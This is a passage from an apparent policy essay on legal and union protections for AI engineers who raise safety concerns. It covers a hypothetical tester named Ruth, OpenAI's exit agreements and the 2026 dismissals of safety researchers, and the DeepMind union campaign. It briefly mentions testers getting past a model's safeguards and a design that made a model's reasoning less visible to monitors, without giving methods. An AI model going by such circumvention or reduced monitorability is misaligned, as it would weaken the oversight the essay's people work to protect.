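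Ruth's logs are also a security risk, because anyone who obtained them could try the method testers used to get past the safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggests that a single official channel would be easier to secure and would bring reports to the agency best placed to respond. That argument is weaker in California, where LawAI found that the channels for reporting to the state are not required to be anonymous or confidential.

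Another objection is that a professional society may not want to handle engineers' reports. The IEEE closed its ethics hotline for fear of lawsuits and now refuses reports about members' employers. Giving engineers a legal right to contact it would achieve little unless it agreed to respond.

A limited version seems worth trying. A state could approve particular bodies to receive engineers' reports, as the UK does with its listed regulators, if they can store information securely and keep employees of competitors away from the case. Engineers could send them a description of the danger and the test results, but not model weights or working jailbreaks. The body would advise the engineer and pass serious cases to the attorney general with a technical opinion. It would need legal immunity for advice given in good faith, since the IEEE closed its hotline for fear of liability.

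Until a law like that exists, engineers can get some help from Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative that lets them put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. It might help Ruth find out whether a simulated network is a fair test of a real hospital, though she may not get an answer by six o'clock.

She should speak to a lawyer first if she can. On Thursday afternoon she should send her report to her manager and, if she is willing to go outside the company, to the attorney general. She should say that the release may breach the company's framework and that the company's public risk summary could mislead people if it leaves out the eleven break-ins, provided she has reasonable cause to believe both. These would be reports of legal breaches, so they do not depend on how a court defines a catastrophic risk. She should not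 send the logs to the IEEE. Her report might not stop the model from going on sale on Friday, but if the company dismissed her the following week, she would have a good claim for retaliation.

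## Disputes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

California law would not protect Ruth if she sent her logs to an outside safety group. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contact with outside safety groups, although the researchers deny sharing anything confidential. Two other disputes, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Google DeepMind in autumn 2026, were about contracts that stopped people from criticising the company after they left.

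### Vested shares and a lifelong promise

When Daniel Kokotajlo left his research job at OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he refused, putting nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk. The company backed down after the press covered the story.

A confidentiality clause protects a company's secrets, whereas a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and public facts. An engineer who calls her former employer reckless, citing only its press releases, reveals no secrets but may still breach a non-disparagement clause.

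Employees expect to lose unvested shares when they leave, but Kokotajlo's shares had already vested. If Ruth's company used the same terms, refusing to sign the exit agreement would also put the vested half of her grant at risk.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted to be able to raise concerns both internally and in public without fear of retaliation, as The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked AI companies for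 four commitments:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by taking away vested financial benefits.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would let current and former staff raise such concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
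4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It added that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That summer its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post that the company had removed non-disparagement clauses for employees and the terms that let it cancel vested equity, according to a report carried by CapEdge. About a week later, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, sent him a letter in which the equity terms were a key issue.

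Staff therefore got most of what they had asked for on criticism, but they got a company hotline rather than a route to an independent organisation. The 2026 dismissals were partly about contact with such organisations.

Kokotajlo also won through publicity rather than a legal right, so another company could try the same terms and might succeed if nobody noticed. American financial law is stricter. Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company breaks the law by imposing an agreement that stops people from reporting to the SEC, even if it never enforces the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. They want Congress to pass a similar rule for AI. An exact copy would protect people who contacted a regulator, but it would not have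 covered Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public.

No professional body took part in this dispute, so any claim about what one could have added is conjecture. A licence would probably have made little difference, because a licensed engineer's duty is to warn her employer and the appropriate authority. A protected channel to a professional body would have had the same limit.

A professional society could have done more, since the evidence was a written agreement. When the IEEE investigated Virginia Edgerton's dismissal, it had to reconstruct an argument between an engineer and her manager. An ethics committee could have read OpenAI's exit agreement and told members which terms conflicted with their duty to disclose dangers. It could also have asked every large AI company for its standard exit terms and published the answers. No member would have had to come forward, and the society would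 have faced less legal risk because it would not have had to decide who was telling the truth about a dismissal.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's changes to its exit terms did not help people who said it had dismissed them for raising concerns. In April 2024 the company fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

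Aschenbrenner had also given the board a memo about the company's security. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes his claim that the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. Aschenbrenner says the company later told him that it had chosen "a firing and not a warning" because of the memo.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch she considered risky and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger protection, cite the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation.

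An employer can also punish someone for two reasons at once. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI might have disciplined him for the document anyway, but it fired him instead of warning him because of the memo. SB 53 suits such cases because its test is whether a protected report *contributed* to the punishment, but it became law after Aschenbrenner was fired.

### The three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, which is whether people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July hack of the software company Hugging Face. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term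 "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees had popularised it.

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reported. The company told Huo that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

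The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in their own posts. Each described a different accusation.

Korbak said the company told him only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was going on.

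Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and could not remove it herself. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

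### What OpenAI was looking for

The investigation reportedly began with a leak to the press. In September an article described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve its performance but make its reasoning less visible. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Free Press Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

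OpenAI found that the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, a safety research group (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Bloomberg had reported that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). That may not be the same as a model's design, and OpenAI has not published the material.

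The researchers deny being the source of the September article. They say they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to models that people cannot monitor. The Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), describes them as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

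But that campaign could also have given them a motive to tell outsiders about Astra, so it does not show that they kept the design secret. Disappearing messages do not show that they leaked it either, because people use them both to hide wrongdoing and to limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone.

OpenAI had some reason to be nervous, as the dismissals came only weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But OpenAI had itself given METR and Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, six days of access to investigate the Hugging Face hack. That access would not have entitled Redwood's staff to learn how an unreleased model worked, but it does make contact between the two organisations less suspicious.

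OpenAI did not dismiss all 394 people who signed the petition for slower development, but this is weak evidence in the company's defense, because dismissing some employees can be enough to frighten the rest. Wang and her colleagues say the dismissals did frighten staff. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

It would help to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who used disappearing messages or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. The researchers' allegation would look much stronger if OpenAI had only warned employees who did the same things but had never argued about safety.

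### Were they whistleblowers?

When the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote, "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers." Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that existing law generally does not protect Californians who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought the law "probably shouldn't" protect them. He added that this did not make the dismissals right and that he would wait for more facts.

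Bullock's reading of the law looks correct, but it applies only if the researchers disclosed something. They say they never shared confidential information and that their contact with outsiders was part of their work. This is a good defense against an accusation of leaking, but it complicates a whistleblower claim, because it is hard to argue both that there was no disclosure and that the law protected it.

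The researchers might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. For a dismissal on 1 October, California's 90-day presumption of retaliation covers reports made since 3 July, which would include most of the concerns they raised internally about the Hugging Face hack. They would still have to identify a report about a breach of the law or a catastrophic danger. A general argument that AI companies should slow down, or keep their models monitorable, might not qualify.

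They could also have taken their concerns to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A report to his office about a suspected breach of the law would have been protected. According to Nolan, Bonta issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents.

In August, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), not including California, had already written to Altman about the hack. They demanded that no one at OpenAI suffer for protected whistleblowing or for reporting "unlawful or harmful activities", according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. "Harmful" covers more than most whistleblower laws do, but a demand in a letter gives an employee no right to sue.

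On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also wanted the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

Their letter describes a case much like Ruth's. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees used the internal route that the law protects best, and it did not prevent the hack.

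The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. By early December, no reply seems to have become public, none of the three appears to have sued, and no authority has announced a finding on the dismissals.

### What an outside inquiry could have settled

The facts are still in dispute because OpenAI investigated, judged and dismissed the researchers itself. If they had held licences, OpenAI could have complained to the licensing board that they had broken a client's or employer's confidence. The board would have had to state the charge and hold a hearing, where the researchers could have questioned the company's witnesses. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and neither did the BART engineers in 1972. But OpenAI could still have dismissed the researchers without complaining to any board, and a company that preferred to keep its reasons vague would probably do so. Even if the board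 had cleared the three, it could not have given them their jobs back.

An inquiry by a professional society would have been harder in the OpenAI case than in Edgerton's, which the IEEE could decide without settling the technical dispute. Almost everything in the OpenAI case depends on what the researchers told Greenblatt and others. Some of those messages may no longer exist, and OpenAI is unlikely to show secret designs to volunteers who may work for its competitors. The IEEE's procedure would also have been slow. A request filed on the day of the dismissals could have taken until 29 January 2027, even without an extension.

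A society could still have asked OpenAI for a written account of its reasons and publicized any refusal. The researchers had publicly asked for such an account. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

A protected channel to a professional body might have been more useful, but only for some of their work. Suppose Balesni had wanted to warn someone that a new design made a model dangerously difficult to monitor. An approved body could have taken a description of the danger, without the design, and kept a dated copy. If OpenAI had later accused him of leaking, both sides could have checked what he sent, which is impossible with disappearing messages.

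The channel would have been little use for the rest. Korbak was answering an evaluator's questions in the middle of an investigation, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on commitments. Neither could do that work by filing formal reports, and both needed clear rules about what they could say to whom.

### Company rules for talking to outsiders

OpenAI arranges outside testing of its models itself. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company invites outside experts to test its models, partly to check its safety claims and guard against blind spots. The integrity hotline that OpenAI described in 2024 takes anonymous concerns inside the company. Neither the testing nor the hotline is much help to an employee who wants to ask an outside expert about a worrying result.

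On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. The researchers urged the company to keep that promise and to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". In its internal memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, but that agreement does not establish what engineers may send to METR.

Giving evaluators more access would not by itself make it safe for employees to confide in them. A METR evaluator with a desk at OpenAI would still work for METR, and so would probably not count as a colleague under section 1102.5(b). OpenAI could address this by contract, naming the evaluators whom staff may approach without permission, listing what nobody may share, such as model weights and unreleased designs, and promising not to punish anyone who follows the rules. The company would also benefit,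 because employees who used disappearing messages instead of an approved channel would find that choice harder to justify.

The value of a promise like this depends on its enforcement. It would be more credible if the contract with the evaluator also included it, because OpenAI could not then quietly withdraw it from employees alone.

### Liguori and the clause at DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. She had joined in 2023 and first worked on AI that routes electricity through the grid more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she came to doubt her role after learning about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and arms makers. In April 2026, the day after Google announced a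 classified AI contract with the Pentagon, she stopped working and stayed away on sick leave and holiday.

In her resignation letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She objected to contracts that Google had already signed, whereas most of the AI researchers who resigned publicly that autumn feared what future systems might do.

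She also spoke to the BBC, and a dispute over DeepMind's employment contracts then intensified. The Washington Post reported on 3 November that some London staff had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. The newspaper had seen one of the contracts and interviewed two employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Google said it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Staff also want it to remove the clause from existing contracts.

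*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that dozens of them joined an internal discussion about the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if it was unenforceable.

Google's answer is better than OpenAI's original position in 2024, because nobody has reported that Google threatened anyone's vested shares. But its answer leaves out the people who have worked at DeepMind longest and may know the most. They have to rely on a promise that Google could withdraw. That promise is about former employees, so it does not settle whether current ones could lose their jobs for speaking.

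If Google never means to enforce the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it. If it wants to keep some protection against, for instance, a former executive who disparages its products to win customers for a rival, it could exempt criticism about risks and harms, as the "Right to Warn" letter proposed two years earlier.

British law already prevents Google from using the clause against an engineer who properly reports a danger to a regulator. Whistleblower law may not protect Liguori's statements, because the contracts were public knowledge and her view that AI will do more harm than good is more an opinion than a disclosure of information. A non-disparagement clause matters most for statements like these.

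For the same reason, a protected channel to a professional body would have done little for her. She had no secret test result to report, and she wanted her colleagues and the public to hear her. A licence would not have helped much either, unless the profession had banned its members from working on military AI. Such a ban is unlikely because engineers disagree too much about that work.

The ACM's code leaves such decisions to individual judgement, so an ACM committee could have supported her by saying publicly that leaving was consistent with professional ethics. But she had left over what Google sold, and no professional society can veto a company's choice of customers. Some of her colleagues hope a union could bargain for a right to refuse such projects.

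SB 53 stops Ruth's company from using her contract to block a protected report to the attorney general, but the company could try to enforce her non-disparagement clause if she resigned and called it reckless on social media. She should get written permission before she discusses the eleven break-ins with anyone at METR, and keep copies of what she sends. If the company dismisses her and offers her money to sign an agreement, she should show it to a lawyer first.

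## Can a union win the right to refuse a project?

After a staff revolt in 2018, Google publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the promise from its website in February 2025. Employees could not stop the removal, because a statement on a company website is not normally a term of their contracts. A group of staff at Google DeepMind in London now want a union to negotiate promises that Google could not withdraw on its own.

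### The campaign at DeepMind

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Soon afterwards, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition, which means the employer accepts a union as the staff's representative in negotiations.

Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that the employees wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the deleted pledge, establish an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. A DeepMind employee wrote in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that the union would also seek assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

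Of the demands, the right to refuse would affect an engineer like Ruth most directly. The first two would change what Google sells, and an ethics body might do so too. A right to refuse would limit what Google could do to an employee who refuses to work on a project.

The 98% figure covers only union members, and DeepMind pointed out that its staff as a whole had not voted. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that on 19 May the company rejected voluntary recognition but offered to keep talking through Acas, a public conciliation service. The talks failed, and on 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a tribunal that can require a British employer to bargain. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, quotes a CWU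 official who said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith from the start.

Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles". *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200, which may be a count of the whole office. It is a sympathetic account based on interviews with two employees and Sofia Liguori. The ballot had still not taken place when Steinhorn wrote it on 1 December.

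### How a union obtains recognition in Britain

Most recognition agreements in Britain are voluntary (Old Square Chambers, *Recognition and the law*, 2020). If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can seek statutory recognition. The CAC's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the stages for applications received since 30 October 2026.

1. The union asks the employer in writing to recognise it for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to answer. If it offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20.
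2. If they do not agree, the union applies to the CAC. A panel of three normally has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the unit must already belong to the union. Two unions applying together must show that they will cooperate.
3. If the employer disputes who belongs in the unit, the panel gives the sides 20 working days to agree and then has 10 to decide. It must put effective management ahead of every other consideration.
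4. If most of the unit are union members, the panel can recognise the union without a ballot. Otherwise an independent person runs a secret ballot, normally within 20 working days of being appointed.
5. The union wins if more people vote for it than against it.
6. The two sides then try to agree how they will bargain. If they cannot, the panel imposes a procedure that a court can enforce.

Parliament recently made two of these stages easier. Since 6 April 2026, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a union no longer has to show in advance that most of the unit would probably support it. It also no longer needs the votes of 40% of the whole unit. In a unit of 1,000 where 300 people vote, 151 votes would now be enough, whereas the old rule required 400. But a union with 151 known supporters would have little leverage over Google. The organisers told Steinhorn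 that they hope more than half the staff will vote.

If the two sides cannot agree on the bargaining unit and the panel uses all the time the rules allow, without extensions, the DeepMind ballot should take place by about late February 2027. Disputes over the unit can cause delay. The same CWU branch is seeking recognition for the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The two sides there could not agree on the position of managers, and the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

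Google's management cannot lawfully dismiss or threaten people to influence the vote, or offer them money to vote a particular way. If it dismissed a union official for that purpose, the panel could recognise the union without waiting for a ballot. On 30 October, unions also gained a right to seek access to workplaces. Days later, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

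If the CWU and Unite lost, they could not apply again for substantially the same unit for three years. Technology workers do not always vote for a union. In November 2026, days after Rockstar launched *Grand Theft Auto VI*, its staff voted against a recognition deal (Kerr (2026), in *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*).

### Does bargaining stop at pay, hours and holidays?

According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, DeepMind argues that a recognised union could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies staff work on. The company used similar language in its public statement in May, saying it had declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)).

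The company is right about what the law compels. The recognition statute defines collective bargaining as negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays". A longer definition elsewhere in the same Act includes discipline and the allocation of work, which would naturally cover a right to refuse a project, but that definition does not apply to compulsory recognition. The CAC cannot widen the list either. When it was about to impose a bargaining procedure in *Method Decision*, its panel told the parties that it had to confine itself to the three subjects. Ministers can add pensions, but adding ethics would probably take a new Act.

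The next line of the statute lets the parties agree to negotiate on other matters, before or after recognition, so the company would be wrong if it meant that they may not. DeepMind could choose whether to bargain over a conscience clause, a term that lets a worker decline certain work on moral grounds without penalty.

The three compulsory subjects may also be broader than they seem. The airline Jet2 had to recognise its pilots' union but refused to negotiate over most of the union's proposals on rosters, saying they did not relate to hours or holidays. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), Lord Justice Underhill of the Court of Appeal found nothing in the statute that limits bargaining to proposals that would give individual pilots contractual rights. The court held that the union could bargain over nearly all of its proposals, according to Employment Cases Update's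 *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd [2017] EWCA Civ 20*.

The DeepMind unions could use that decision by framing part of a conscience clause as a pay claim. They might propose that an employee who declines a project on moral grounds keeps her salary and bonus while she works on something else. Because this proposal relates to pay, the company would arguably have to discuss it. A court might disagree and find that the proposal is really about the allocation of work. It might also find that "pay" excludes shares. Jet2 argued that a share scheme was not pay, and the court did not decide the point, which matters to AI engineers who receive much of their compensation in shares.

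Even then, the company would only have to negotiate. A court can order an employer to follow the bargaining procedure, but the procedure does not require the employer to accept a proposal.

### Striking over a conscience clause

A union can call a strike to press an employer on subjects outside the compulsory list. The DeepMind campaign has discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Since February 2026, firing someone for taking part in protected industrial action has been unfair dismissal, however long the action lasts. The protection previously ended after 12 weeks, according to Peninsula's *Trade union changes under ERA 2025 now in force*.

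The action is protected only if the union holds a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. A strike to make Google drop a military contract might fail that test. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

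That is close to what the DeepMind staff want. Lord Cross later warned, in *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation*, that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer add a term about it to employment contracts. A right to refuse would change each employee's duties, so a dispute over it should be more likely to qualify, especially if the union balloted on it separately from the demand to end the company's contracts.

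### A clause that one engineer can enforce

If DeepMind granted the right to refuse projects in a collective agreement, British law would presume that the parties did not intend the agreement to be legally enforceable, as Old Square Chambers notes. The terms of a collective agreement usually gain legal force by becoming part of each employee's contract, and not every term is suitable for that.

*Malone v British Airways* (2010), which the judges in the Jet2 case discussed, shows that a union can win a promise its members cannot enforce. British Airways had agreed with its unions on a minimum number of cabin crew for each flight. The judges in *Malone* held that this promise was binding "only in honour" and that individual crew members could not enforce it, because a small group could then have halted a flight by refusing to work with fewer. They thought the consequences for the airline so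 serious that the parties could not have intended them.

A clause that let any engineer halt a release could fail for the same reason. One that protected only the engineer's job and pay and left the company free to ask somebody else would have a much better chance. The agreement should also say expressly that the clause forms part of each employee's contract.

French journalists have had a conscience clause since 1935. Under the Labour Code, a journalist may leave if the character or orientation of her newspaper changes markedly and the change harms her honour, reputation or moral interests. The law then treats her departure like a dismissal, so the publisher must pay her severance of at least a month's salary for each year of service, up to 15 years.

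If the same rule covered AI laboratories, Liguori could have argued that Google changed its orientation when it deleted the weapons pledge. After about three years at DeepMind, she might have received three months' salary. The payment would have made resigning cheaper, but it would not have let her keep her job while refusing the work. It would also have been little help to someone with unvested shares like Ruth's, which vest at about $37,500 a month.

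A 2016 French law comes closer to a right of refusal. It lets journalists refuse to sign an article that someone has altered against their will, and it bars employers from forcing them to act against a professional conviction formed in keeping with the publication's ethics charter. Management and the journalists' representatives write the charter together. A laboratory and its union could likewise agree in advance on a list of the kinds of work that engineers may decline. Engineers could then refuse that work without having to prove that their moral objections were reasonable.

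The charter would have to cover single tasks as well as projects. DeepMind's staff have asked for a right to refuse projects, and their main concern is military use. Ruth is willing to work on her project but objects, for safety reasons, to signing one form. A clause written only with weapons in mind might not help her.

### What an American employer must discuss

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 would govern a union at Ruth's company. If most of those voting in an official election choose the union, the employer must bargain with it over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The last phrase makes the American list of bargaining subjects much longer than the British one.

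In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court held that an employer and a union may discuss any lawful subject, but may insist on their position to the point of deadlock only on wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court held that an employer did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business, though it did have to bargain over the effects on staff.

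By that reasoning, a union probably could not insist that an AI company give up a military customer or delay a model. A rule against firing anyone for declining a task is different, because discipline and work assignments are ordinary conditions of employment. The company could object that a right to withhold approval of releases would in effect give engineers control over them. That objection would be weaker if the rule let a manager assign the approval to another qualified engineer.

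### When a protest about a product is protected

American law protects employees who act together, even if they have no union. Section 7 of the Act covers "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", so a company may not dismiss two colleagues for jointly complaining about their hours. Complaints about what the company makes have much weaker protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute with their station, handed out leaflets attacking its programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the court regarded them as disloyal.

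The law generally protects employees who walk out over their working conditions, but not those who stay at work, draw their pay and refuse part of the job. The law might therefore protect Ruth and her colleagues if they all went home in protest at being pressed to sign inaccurate forms. It would probably not protect Ruth if she stayed at her desk and left the form blank, although that would disrupt the company less.

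Google employees have both won and lost protests about the company's products. They won in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published the pledge that it later deleted. The employees had little legal protection for a protest about a customer, but Google gave in because it did not want to lose them.

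In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, the Israeli contract that had troubled Liguori. Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (2026) puts the value of the contract, which Google shares with Amazon, at $1.2 billion. Google dismissed 28 people within days and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count. It said protesters had occupied offices and obstructed colleagues, but some of those dismissed said they had only watched.

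The dismissed staff complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, but no ruling seems to have become public. Their case had two weaknesses. The protest was mainly about a customer, though the organisers also objected to the treatment of Palestinian and Muslim colleagues, which is closer to a working condition. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1939 that employers may dismiss workers for occupying their premises. Employees who only watched the protest, or only signed a letter about the treatment of colleagues, would have had a better claim than those who sat in an executive's office.

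### Who counts as a manager

The Act excludes supervisors, who have authority over other employees and use their own judgement in exercising it. Ruth supervises nobody, so this does not affect her. The courts have also excluded managerial employees, who make or carry out the employer's policies, even if nobody reports to them.

In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a university's professors were managerial employees because they effectively decided what it taught, to whom and on what terms, so the university did not have to bargain with their union. Ruth's company could argue that people who decide whether a model goes on sale are managerial too. It would probably lose, because the court distinguished the professors from professionals who only make routine decisions about the projects they work on, and Ruth only reports whether a model has passed a test.

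But the argument would become stronger if engineers gained more power, because staff on a committee with the final say over releases would look more like Yeshiva's professors. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union might win staff a place in the company's ethics reviews, or even on the board of its parent, Alphabet. In the United States, a union that won its members real control over releases could put their right to unionize at risk. A conscience clause does not carry this risk, because declining a task is not managing the company.

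### The engineers' union at Boeing

Professional engineers in the United States have unionised before. The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA) has bargained with Boeing for decades. In February 2000 about 17,000 Boeing engineers and technical workers began a 40-day strike, and they returned to work with pay rises and bonuses. Some of the strikers certified aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the strike slowed deliveries.

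Those engineers had a union and an official role in which the company could not easily replace them, and the two together gave them more power than either would have alone. If the law required a licensed engineer's seal on every AI release, as some licensing proposals would, a strike by licensed engineers could have a similar effect.

The strike was about pay and benefits, however. SPEEA's contract did not give its members a veto over designs, and the union did not prevent Boeing's later safety failures. The union has been more useful to individual engineers after a dispute. In 2024 SPEEA accused Boeing of retaliating against two engineers who had pressed the company to re-examine earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787. Boeing said it had investigated and found no retaliation. The union took the matter to the National Labor Relations Board because Boeing would not give it the report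 of that investigation. An engineer without a union would have had to ask for the report alone, and her employer could have ignored her. Boeing could also have ignored a request from the IEEE, because it has no duty to bargain with the IEEE.

### How much leverage do the staff have?

DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries so much about losing them that it has made no layoffs in years. Liguori, who took part in the union campaign before she resigned, argues that Gemini and its rivals need continuous maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes". She may be right about a long strike, but a short one would probably leave the current models running and only delay the next version. That delay would still hurt a company racing its competitors.

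Several things weaken the staff's position. Steinhorn cites official figures that put union membership at 3.7% in American computing and mathematical occupations, against about 10% in other work. The Alphabet Workers Union, which American staff formed in 2021, has members at Google, but Google does not bargain with it over their contracts. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had left them with less leverage than they had during the Maven protest.

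Giving in would also be riskier for Google than it was in 2018. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google now has to weigh the loss of some researchers in London against the possibility of similar treatment.

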